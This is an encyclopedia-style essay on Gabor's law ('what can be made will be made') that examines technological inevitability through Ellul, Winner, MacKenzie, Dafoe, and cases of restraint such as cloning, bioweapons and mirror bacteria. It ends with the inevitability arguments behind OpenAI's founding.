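# Gabor's law, "what can be made will be made", and the idea that technology is inevitable

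## Where the saying comes from and what it claims, 1963 to 1977

Gabor's law is the saying that "what can be made will be made", meaning that somebody will eventually develop any device or technique that is technically feasible. It is named after Dennis Gabor (1900–1979), a Hungarian-British physicist who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for inventing holography, a way of recording and reconstructing three-dimensional images. He also wrote about technology and society, chiefly in *Inventing the Future* (1963), *Innovations* (1970) and *The Mature Society* (1972).

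The saying is closely related to two other ideas. Technological inevitability is the claim that a feasible technology will arrive whatever any person or government decides. The technological imperative is the idea that being able to do something creates a pressure, a need or a duty to do it, and writers disagree about which. People invoke the saying and both ideas when someone proposes not building something, whether a bomb or, more recently, an AI system.

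### Did Gabor say it?

The attribution to Gabor is unconfirmed. The saying circulates in several wordings, without a page reference to any of the three books. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) surveys two centuries of writing on the fear that technology has escaped human control, but its index has no entry for Gabor. Chandler's *Technological or Media Determinism* (1995) illustrates the technological imperative with quotations from several people, none of them Gabor. This is weak evidence that the saying was attributed to him late, or outside academic writing.

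The earliest attributed version of the idea found so far is a remark about the atomic bomb by the French anthropologist and politician Jacques Soustelle: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Chandler takes it from *The Technological Society* by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. If the remark was already in the French edition, it predates anything Gabor published on the future.

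Gabor's best-known line is hard to reconcile with the law. In *Inventing the Future* he wrote that the future cannot be predicted, but "futures can be invented". The blog post *Invent the Future* (2019) and TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* together reproduce the surrounding passage. Gabor begins it by saying that we are still the masters of our fate. Reasoning, he argues, even with computers to help, can only map what he calls the "probability space", the range of states the world might move into as things look today. Tomorrow one of those states will have come about and the map will be different. Inventions, both social and technical, keep widening the space, "for good or for evil".

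The two ideas do not flatly contradict each other. Perhaps every feasible machine does get built, and what people choose is how to live with the results. Still, someone who believed that would have had little reason to write about inventing futures, in the plural. A notice of the book in the journal *Management Decision*, *Inventing the Future* (1971), took its message to be that how man shapes his environment is largely a matter of free choice. (The famous line has itself changed hands. People in the technology business usually credit a version of it to the computer scientist Alan Kay, as the author of *Invent the Future* did until he looked it up.)

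If the law was Gabor's after all, he was more likely complaining about technology than endorsing the idea. Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes* quotes him as saying in *Innovations* that the most urgent problem of present technology was to repair the damage done by yesterday's. In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, Gabor (1971) asked the next generation to give first priority to "wise social institutions" that keep the peace. *The Mature Society* was about leisure and stability. Maddox (1972), in *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, summarised the book as expressing Gabor's fear that technology would soon satisfy human needs so well that people would lose the sense of challenge that had kept them going.

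Gabor came nearest to the law in an interview that Oltmans (1974) published in German in *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra*. He said that our free society has no braking mechanisms at all, but he was talking about economic growth, not particular inventions. In the same interview he called himself an unashamed believer in "normative" futurology, the kind that sets out where society should go. He wanted to mobilise all of science and technology to produce inventions that were not yet profitable but that the world would need. That wish makes little sense if whatever can be made gets made anyway.

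However, Gabor admitted that he lived for the compulsion to invent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Gabor, Dennis*. He could therefore have coined the maxim to describe people like himself.

### Will, must and ought

Whoever coined it, the saying combines claims that need different kinds of support. Chandler, following a 1968 paper by the planner Hasan Ozbekhan, distinguishes three doctrines called the technological imperative: that people inevitably *will* do whatever is technically possible, in time; that they *must* do it, as an operational requirement; and that they *ought* to do it, as a moral imperative.

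The forecast is about what happens, so historical evidence can count for or against it. The practical necessity depends on a goal, so one can ask what that goal is and whether it is worth having. The duty is a moral claim, which no number of inventions that people have built could establish. None of the three implies either of the others. For example, Chandler imagines a fatalist who reasons that because we can now destroy the planet, we eventually will, and one can believe this without thinking that we should.

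The mathematician John von Neumann made the forecast when he wrote that technological possibilities are "irresistible to man". By Chandler's account he wrote this with some alarm, so he did not mean it as a recommendation. He also gave a cause, that people are tempted by what is possible. This makes his claim easier to dispute, because temptations differ in strength and people resist some of them when the consequences are bad enough.

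Soustelle's remark is harder to interpret because "necessary" could mean that the bomb was bound to come, that some country could not safely do without it, or that building it was right. A reader can accept the remark because the bomb's inevitability sounds like a historical fact, and come away believing that building it was right, which excuses the builders.

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm stated the duty openly in *The Revolution of Hope* (1968). He wrote that the foremost principle of technological society is that "something ought to be done because it is technically possible to do so". Fromm was describing the principle, not defending it, and Winner, who quotes him, thinks "technomania" is a better name for it. Hardly anyone defends the duty when it is stated by itself, but people assume it when they go from "we could" to "so let's" without giving a reason.

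These ideas overlap with the larger doctrine of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Chandler describes it as a theory in which technology is the prime mover of history, though he notes that some critics use the term only for the belief that technical developments are unstoppable. A person can accept one half of the first definition without the other. They might think that every feasible machine will get built but that societies decide what becomes of it, or that machines remake societies but that accidents of money and politics determine which machines a society gets. Gabor's law concerns only the first half, where machines come from.

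### Ellul's system and Mumford's taboo

Ellul gave the fullest argument that technology develops by its own logic. He wrote about *technique*, his term for machines and all other methods that people adopt because they are efficient, whether in engineering, administration or advertising. In *The Technological Society*, he declared that technique had become autonomous and obeyed its own laws. Ellul (1980) explained this in *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, by a mechanism he called self-augmentation, which does not require technology to have a will.

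In Ellul's account, progress comes mostly from thousands of small improvements, each made by a specialist working on a precise problem, and none of these technicians sees or directs the whole. They are interchangeable, so if technicians in several advanced countries have the same equipment and the same problems, they will make the same discovery a few months apart. Chandler notes that other writers also treat simultaneous invention as evidence of inevitability. The results then create new problems that only more technology seems able to solve. Once farmers use pesticides, the insects adapt, and going back would leave the farmers worse off than before. Better packaging produces more refuse, which calls for incinerators. Organisations also add to the growth, as when a body of engineers and workers that exists to build roads goes on building them after the network is adequate. Rivalry between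 firms or nations drives further growth, which Ellul thinks nobody wants as such.

Ellul compares the process to counting, since one can always add another number. But the comparison fits only part of what Gabor's law needs, because someone who counts reaches every number in turn. Inventions have no single order, and a society can develop one line of technology a long way while leaving another alone. Ellul partly concedes this, saying that he means the technological system as a whole and that a particular technology can obviously be stopped for a time. He also grants that carrying out an invention may take huge investments that are not always possible, and that a society must already accept new techniques before the process can run. His argument therefore mostly supports the claim that technology as a whole cannot be stopped. Even if he is right that the total keeps growing, it does not follow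 that any given feasible thing will be made.

Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, explained much the same behaviour as obedience. In *The Pentagon of Power* (1970) he likened the technological imperative to a primitive taboo, an arbitrary rule that Western society had accepted without question. On his account, the rule obliges people to keep inventing and then to give in to whatever the inventors offer. The comparison is an attack, because a taboo lasts only as long as people keep it. According to Winner, Mumford also held that people can choose between large authoritarian systems and small-scale tools and crafts, and that the West was drawn to the large systems by greed, pride and hunger for power rather than by technical necessity.

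Winner is unconvinced by the part of this argument that rests on a flaw in human nature. He thinks the evidence about early humans is too thin, and that people in many times and places have lived without any urge toward unlimited technological action. That objection counts against von Neumann's "irresistible" at least as much as against Mumford. But Winner makes a very similar point about the taboo himself. He says that proposals to limit innovation by rational or humane planning break a "fundamental taboo", and that even critics of technology feel they must first swear that its benefits outweigh its injuries.

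### What a chosen technology requires

Winner uses "technological imperative" in a narrower sense, which corresponds to the practical necessity in Chandler's list. He says technologies are structures that work only if people rearrange the surroundings to suit them. Some of the requirements are instrumental, such as other devices, skills and organisations, and others are economic, such as energy, materials and labour. A new technique can also create a scarcity. Winner's example is that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons could transplant them.

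On this reasoning, if you choose a means to a result, you must also supply the conditions it needs to work, and whatever those conditions need in turn. Winner's example is electricity. A society that decides to use electrical apparatus for many of the basic activities of life needs everything that supplies current, including enough power plants to meet demand. Because failing to meet this requirement would mean discomfort or even death, it starts to feel like a moral standard, and anyone who questions the next power plant looks malicious, stupid or mad.

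That last step shows how a "must" can turn into an "ought" without anybody arguing for it. But the whole chain depends on a society first choosing to adopt electricity. Nothing in the chain implies that it will, so Winner's imperative does not support the forecast that whatever is feasible will get built. The "must" is also never quite absolute, because a society can use less current or produce the same comfort by other means, though the cost of doing so changes over time. Chandler makes the same point about nuclear power, which can seem too expensive to abandon, although a country with the political will could do it.

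Winner worries that people seldom know a technology's requirements when they choose it. A society can end up making enormous investments that it never chose and might have wanted to avoid. If he is right, the time to refuse a technology is early, when people know least about it.

Winner also noticed that people who write about technical change tend to believe two incompatible things: that industrialisation advances by its own momentum, and that it results from the free decisions of inventors, investors and governments. Clark Kerr, a scholar of industrial society whom Winner treats as a judicious author, wrote that argument against industrialisation was now futile and that there was "no turning back". The political scientist David Apter called modernisation "our rock", after the boulder that Sisyphus must push uphill forever, yet he also held that to be modern means to see life as alternatives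 and choices. Writers usually reconcile the two beliefs by saying that people choose freely within limits set by history. Winner doubts that this freedom means much if every available choice is merely the next step in technical expansion.

The critics have the same trouble. Ellul told his American readers that things would go as he described *if* man did not pull himself together and assert himself, which makes his claim a warning rather than a strict law. Winner thinks both descriptions are partly right. No one steers some of these processes, but people are also disposed to let them run, which he calls at one point a "voluntary determinism". He readily admits that many changes are truly chosen.

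### A forecast without a date

People still rely most often on the forecast in Gabor's law, that every feasible thing will eventually be built. The forecast is hard to test because it sets no date. When a critic points to a feasible machine that nobody has built, a defender can always answer "not yet".

A little arithmetic shows how cheap "eventually" is. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1% chance that someone builds a certain device, and that this chance never changes. After about seventy years the odds that it exists are even, and after five hundred years they are above 99%. Now suppose the yearly chance is 20%. The odds are even after about three years. The law is as good as true in both cases, but for anyone who has to live through the interval they are very different worlds, and a policy that moved a technology from the second to the first would have achieved a great deal without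 refuting Gabor's law at all. (If the policy could push the yearly chance down toward zero and keep it falling, even "eventually" might fail.)

"Can be made" is similarly vague. It might mean only that the laws of physics allow the thing. The forecast is then extremely bold, since physics presumably allows many things that no one will ever bother to make. Or it might mean that people also have the knowledge, parts, money and will to make it. The forecast is then nearly empty, because it means only that people build what they are able to build and have decided to build. A defender under pressure can switch from the first meaning to the second without changing the wording.

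Gabor's own career shows the difficulty of applying the law. He invented holography in 1947, but nobody produced a visual hologram until 1964, after the invention of the laser, so it is unclear whether a hologram "could be made" in 1947. In 1958 he patented a flat television tube, which steered its electron beam with rows of fine wires. The entrepreneur Clive Sinclair took up the idea in the 1970s and spent years on it, but the wires made the tube so hard to manufacture that it never succeeded. One could equally say that the tube was feasible but failed to arrive, that it was never feasible at a price anyone would pay, or that the law held because flat televisions eventually arrived by another route. Much also depends on whether "made" means a single working example or a product in general use.

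The forecast has little content unless one decides in advance what counts as feasible, what counts as made, and how long to wait. Chandler mentions useless inventions that fade away because no one wants them, but these prove little either way. Cases of restraint, where people could have built or used something, had a reason to want it, and deliberately held back, are better evidence.

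## What historians and sociologists found when they examined the claim

### Simultaneous invention

The best evidence for technological inevitability is that people keep inventing the same things independently. Ellul relied on this evidence, but the classic collection of cases is older. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They compiled the list from published histories of science and invention, and it includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They concluded that an invention does not depend on any one inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

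Later writers have added more examples of multiple invention. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, says Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before Gray. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians who counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

This is good evidence that ripe ideas get found, and that history rarely waits for one genius. It is much weaker evidence for Gabor's law, because a feasible device that nobody made could never have appeared on the list. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price supplied a useful picture in 1963. Imagine a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded pickers, each of whom reaches for one apple at random. The number of hands that land on a given apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance that no hand lands on it is 1/e, or about 37%. About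 368 apples get one hand, about 264 get two or more, and about 368 stay on the tree. Price used the picture to explain why multiple discoveries are so common. But it also shows that a world full of them can leave more than a third of the fruit unpicked. (The pickers may of course come back next year, which is the problem of the missing date again.)

There are other reasons to be cautious about the list. Many of its entries are discoveries that one person could make with a telescope or a pencil, while some feasible machines need thousands of people and government funding. The inventors also shared journals, tools and customers, so their inventions were hardly independent of one another. Kelly concedes that a convincing proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result.

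### Which design, and for whom

From the late 1970s, many historians and sociologists stopped asking whether a technology was bound to arrive and began asking why it took the form it did. This approach is called the social shaping of technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who takes this approach, argues in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that whenever someone explains a technology's success by saying it was the best, one should ask "Best for whom?"

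One of MacKenzie's examples is David Noble's history of automated machine tools in the United States. Engineers could have recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. Industry instead chose numerical control, in which someone writes the program away from the shop floor. Noble thought managers preferred it because it gave them power over their workers. MacKenzie accepts much of this but does not accept that control mattered more than profit, since a firm that gave up profit for control would shrink unless something protected it. He thinks managers could not calculate which method would be more profitable, so they acted on a habit of distrusting labour. In a survey that Noble quotes, one engineer admitted that he would mechanise even where workers were slightly cheaper.

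How much this weakens Gabor's law depends on how specifically one describes the technology. Automated machine tools arrived either way, but playback machines were also feasible, and firms built some and then dropped them. This is strong evidence against the idea that there is only one path, but it doesn't help much in judging whether some version of a broadly described device will be built.

Early choices are also hard to undo. MacKenzie points out that a widely adopted technology gets more research and people gain more experience with it, so it improves while its rivals stagnate. A technology may therefore be the best because it was widely adopted.

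The historian Thomas Hughes called a related effect "momentum". He argued that people can steer a large technical system fairly easily while it is young, but that this gets harder once factories, trained staff and investors depend on it. This explains why a technology becomes harder to stop, but it doesn't show that anyone had to start developing it. His early example was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure before the First World War. After the war, it looked for new uses for its plants and engineers, and applied the same skills to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The coal-based petrol cost too much to compete with ordinary petrol, but in 1933 BASF's parent company found a guaranteed buyer in the Nazi government. MacKenzie cites the study to argue that technical change does have momentum, but never "of its own".

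### Predictions that come true because people act on them

MacKenzie's most original objection is that technology's regular trends, which make it look inevitable, persist partly because people expect them to.

From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the supercomputer industry roughly agreed that speeds would rise about tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had therefore decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect components about four times as fast, so he made up the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors. The forecast also discouraged designers from aiming much higher, since doing so risked a costly failure. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, guided investment in much the same way.

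Everyone in those industries wanted faster machines. Missile accuracy is a more troubling case, because some people thought that more accurate nuclear missiles were a bad idea that might tempt a country to strike first. But they did not oppose greater accuracy, because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie says that their failure to oppose it helped make it possible. If he is right, people who repeat Gabor's law in such a debate may help bring the technology about by discouraging opposition.

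He does not claim that believing is enough. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, and they did not.

### Knowledge that can be lost

Even critics of Gabor's law usually grant that an invention, once made, is permanent. MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi tested this on the hardest case, nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories to find out how much of the designers' skill was tacit, meaning learned through practice and impossible to write down fully.

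The early history of the atomic bomb suggested that building one took a great deal more than knowing the principles, which had been fairly clear from the start. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that a bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up in 1942, provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The difficulties included casting explosives without cracks and a plutonium design that the laboratory had to abandon in July 1944.

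Nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s still described their work as an art. They had enormous computer programs, but they said these left out major pieces of physics, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. A newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimate put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty. One man had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed.

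Iraq's programme ran from the mid-1970s to 1991 with plenty of money, imported furnaces and high-speed cameras, and relevant software. It still had no finished design, and the inspectors who took it apart after the Gulf War blamed a lack of skilled people. (Israel had also bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply its plutonium.)

MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might die out, and people would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it. They acknowledge that reinventors would know a bomb is possible, which Soviet leaders did not know for certain until 1945. They also note that nuclear power stations and conventional explosives work would keep some of the skills alive, and that nobody can rule out a cruder bomb that needs less skill. Their argument shows that "can be made" is not a permanent property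 of a device, because a society can lose the ability to make it by not using that ability. It does not show that the world could easily get rid of the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on the same idea and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a country's weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

### Dafoe's defence of a limited determinism

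By the 1990s few academics in the field would defend technological determinism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thought they had rejected too much of it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that when he began a doctorate at Cornell, hoping to explain long-run patterns in technology, his department told him determinism was a straw man.

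He thought the sociologists' methods were good but suited to a different question. Studying who argued for what in a design office can show how people made choices, but it can't explain why archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig, or why farming spread although it probably made the median person less healthy. Human wishes alone cannot easily explain a trend that left most people worse off.

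Dafoe's explanation, set out in a 2015 article, is competition. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his account, if one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours can ignore the technology for a while, but eventually they either copy it or lose resources to that group, whether or not anyone likes the technology.

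He does not expect this to hold everywhere. His most important condition is scale. The pattern should appear across many societies over long periods, but may not be visible in one firm over five years. Competition also has to be severe enough that falling behind does serious harm, and the technology has to give its users an advantage over their rivals. Competition was weak, for example, in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept firearms under tight control for some 250 years while the country was at peace internally and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan had a modern army.

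This is a better theory than Ellul's because it allows for exceptions and helps us find them. It is also narrower than Gabor's law. The process starts only after some group has adopted the technology, and it spreads only what helps in a contest, so a feasible device that helps nobody win might never be made. One difficulty is that people under competitive pressure can't tell whether it is real or imagined. The people who gave up on limiting missile accuracy believed that a rival would go ahead regardless. If the rival believed the same about them, each side was competing only because it expected the other to, and an agreement that both could check might have stopped them.

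### Four cases

If Dafoe is right, restraint should last where it puts a country at little disadvantage to its rivals, and fail where the disadvantage is large. Four biological technologies provide a rough test of this.

Human reproductive cloning has been at least close to feasible for years. The Roslin Institute in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Its researchers started with 277 egg cells, according to *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*; 29 began to grow into embryos, and one lamb was born. Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. A few people wanted to clone humans, and a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning. The most common objection, as The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* notes, is the danger to the women and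 children involved. But weak demand probably matters as much. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says that nobody has really suggested a good reason for doing it. About thirty years after Dolly, there is still no confirmed human clone. That counts against a strict reading of Gabor's law, though it tells us little about how people behave when they badly want a technology.

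Heritable embryo editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Most of his field had agreed that it was too early to try this, but he went ahead with a small team and little publicity. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Parents who carry serious genetic diseases have some reason to want the technique, although most of them can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The norm against heritable editing partly recovered after the scandal, and by the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed a birth outside He's experiment. But that year American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were openly raising money for research on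 editing embryos. So the forecast has come true in one case, but the technique has not come into general use.

Biological weapons already existed before the main attempt to stop them. The United States had produced them since the 1940s. President Nixon gave them up in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. It came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were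 cheating too, which is an example of MacKenzie's mechanism. More than 180 states now belong to the convention and none openly claims to have such weapons, but the US government has continued to accuse Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes. The treaty did not prevent the weapons from being built, but it probably helped keep them out of most countries' ordinary arsenals.

Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" molecules, and a mirror bacterium would use their mirror images throughout. Some biologists wanted to make one out of curiosity about how life works, and mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies.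 They thought it was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody make one. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits. By that summer people openly disagreed about a ban, partly over how to treat simpler technologies that might lead to a mirror cell but have other uses.

Restraint began earlier in this case than in the others, before there were factories or investors to generate the momentum Hughes described. It is too early to call it a success, because a promise not to build the cell is easy to keep while nobody can build it. The promise will be tested if the cell becomes easy to make.

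On the whole, the four cases fit Dafoe's account, and they fit Gabor's law less well. But they are a weak test of Dafoe's account, because only biological weapons offered a state much military advantage, and the country that showed the most restraint with them had a deadlier weapon.

### Counting what nobody built

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has two collections of cases that try to go beyond individual examples. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The list also has a longer set of "plausible" cases, from airships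 to recreational drugs, which the group had not investigated when it last updated the list in 2023.

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount. The group concludes that social norms can hold back even technologies this valuable, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. It also thinks scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Using a technology less can also slow its development. Because fewer nuclear reactors were built, people learned less about how to build them cheaply, which made reactors less attractive. Regulators add to the restraint because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong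 but seldom for blocking something good. The group acknowledges that governments will break norms in secret, and its best example is the Soviet biological weapons program.

AI Impacts itself identifies the main weakness, which is that it is often unclear who would have profited. Cheaper energy and cleaner air would have been worth a great deal to Italy, but no single company could have collected most of that value. Another problem with using these cases against Gabor's law is that they show some people declining or delaying a technology that others went on to use. Nuclear reactors exist, and researchers eventually ran a trial that infected volunteers with covid, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

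Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, has looked at a wider range of cases. His longlist had about 160 candidates when he described it in an online comment, and he said many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) discusses some of them. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and better than many people expected at the time.

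He also explains why we would tend to miss such cases. A new weapon is hard to overlook, but an abandoned proposal is barely recorded, if at all. When we do find one, we are inclined to assume that it would never have worked. That assumption makes the law almost impossible to refute, because every refusal to build a device is then taken as proof that it wasn't feasible.

But people who look for restraint can make the opposite mistake. Maas says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Batteries were also heavy and gave cars a short range, which may be most of the explanation. Several of his cases are delays that have since ended, including electric cars and the neural networks behind modern AI. Others are things people made and used before giving them up, such as the weather control programmes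 of the Vietnam War. By Maas's own account, only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion, and in the rest the reasons were cost, doubts about whether the technology would work, or infighting. No one knows how many tempting and feasible technologies there have been, so we can't work out from either list how often restraint succeeds.

The lists are more useful for showing what made restraint easier. According to Maas, it was easier when a project was long, had an uncertain payoff and yielded nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution was in charge, and when the public was averse to the technology. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all.

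## The argument "if we don't build it, someone else will", 2000 to 2023

People who work on AI use Gabor's law to decide whether to build a system, but rarely defend it as a theory of history. If the system is coming anyway, a person or company that refuses to build it seems to give something up for nothing. This replaceability argument became prominent in debates about AI after a well-known technologist proposed refusing.

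### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics carried a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. A small group might also be able to make them from knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

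Joy considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, but didn't think either would save us. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He said the United States realised that these weapons took an enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy, so it was safer without them. This is a good answer to "someone else will build it", because sometimes others can build a thing only after you have shown them how. But the secret Soviet programme makes the precedent weaker than he suggested.

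He acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Companies all over the world were pursuing these technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and to blow the whistle on one another when necessary.

Joy admitted that a book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, which he read in the 1980s, had left him thinking that incredible progress was perhaps inevitable. That gave him "a sense of calm", and he felt less pressed to solve problems in the present.

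The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up a whole field was impossible. He called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result" of a trend toward smaller parts in every kind of technology, and said there was no central project that anyone could close. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, leave terrorists with a monopoly on it, and be economically ruinous for whoever obeyed it.

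Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, he endorsed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build things that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. He said that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad the limits should be. This is a significant concession, because if people can usefully agree not to make a particular feasible machine, then not everything that can be made will be made. The remaining dispute is about which machines such agreements can cover and how many people have to join them.

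In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, since six billion people would never agree to it. He argued that reckless developers would ignore even Kurzweil's narrow limits, so open societies had to speed up to defend themselves. He also wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved our odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. This ethical claim doesn't depend on whether a ban could work, and someone who holds it has little reason to look hard for one that could.

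John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, criticised Joy for leaving society out of his forecasts. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a small nuclear generator in every home when industrial ones were barely past the design stage.

### Bostrom's conditional version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more careful form, which he called the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009) states in *The Future of Humanity* that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

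Bostrom conjectures that all possible technological capabilities will be achieved unless development stops. He argues that neglected technologies get easier to build as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. He mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or people might never develop something they could have, even though science continued.

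This is better than the bare saying because it concerns broad capabilities rather than particular devices and states a condition. But like the saying, it gives no date, and the words "important" and "basic" leave a defender some room to dismiss counterexamples. It is unclear, for example, whether human cloning would count as an important basic capability. Bostrom's reasoning is also more convincing about neglect than about deliberate prevention. If general progress makes something possible to build with a tiny effort, a ban is harder to enforce, but the same progress may also give inspectors better tools.

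Bostrom writes that having a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and institutions, and on chance, so he doesn't conclude that choices are pointless. If one society learns to design new viruses ten years before it learns to make vaccines quickly, and another learns these in the opposite order, both can end up with the same capabilities, but the first has to survive ten dangerous years. If it doesn't, its development stops, and the conjecture no longer applies because it assumes that development continues.

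The policy that follows is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen (2024) traces its name, differential technological development, to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The idea is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and also spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks less likely to succeed. In a recent version, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), the non-profit AI Futures Project holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but can delay it until the world is ready.

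The policy requires people to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. In AI this is often unclear, because research that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic started building

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from public records. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". It would have a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world, and would offer pay similar to a start-up's.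 Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

In the email, Altman moved quickly from a forecast to a plan. Even if AI is certain to arrive, that is a reason to help build it only if it matters who gets there first and the newcomer would do better than Google. Altman was therefore relying on Bostrom's point that people can influence how a technology develops even if they can't prevent it. He didn't consider, at least in this message, whether a second serious competitor would make Google hurry.

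Musk was certainly worried about a rival. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In 2026 he testified in court that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, in a 2015 conversation. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk came away from it worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI when he testified, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on his account. But emails from the time also show that OpenAI's founders started it because of what they thought another laboratory would do.

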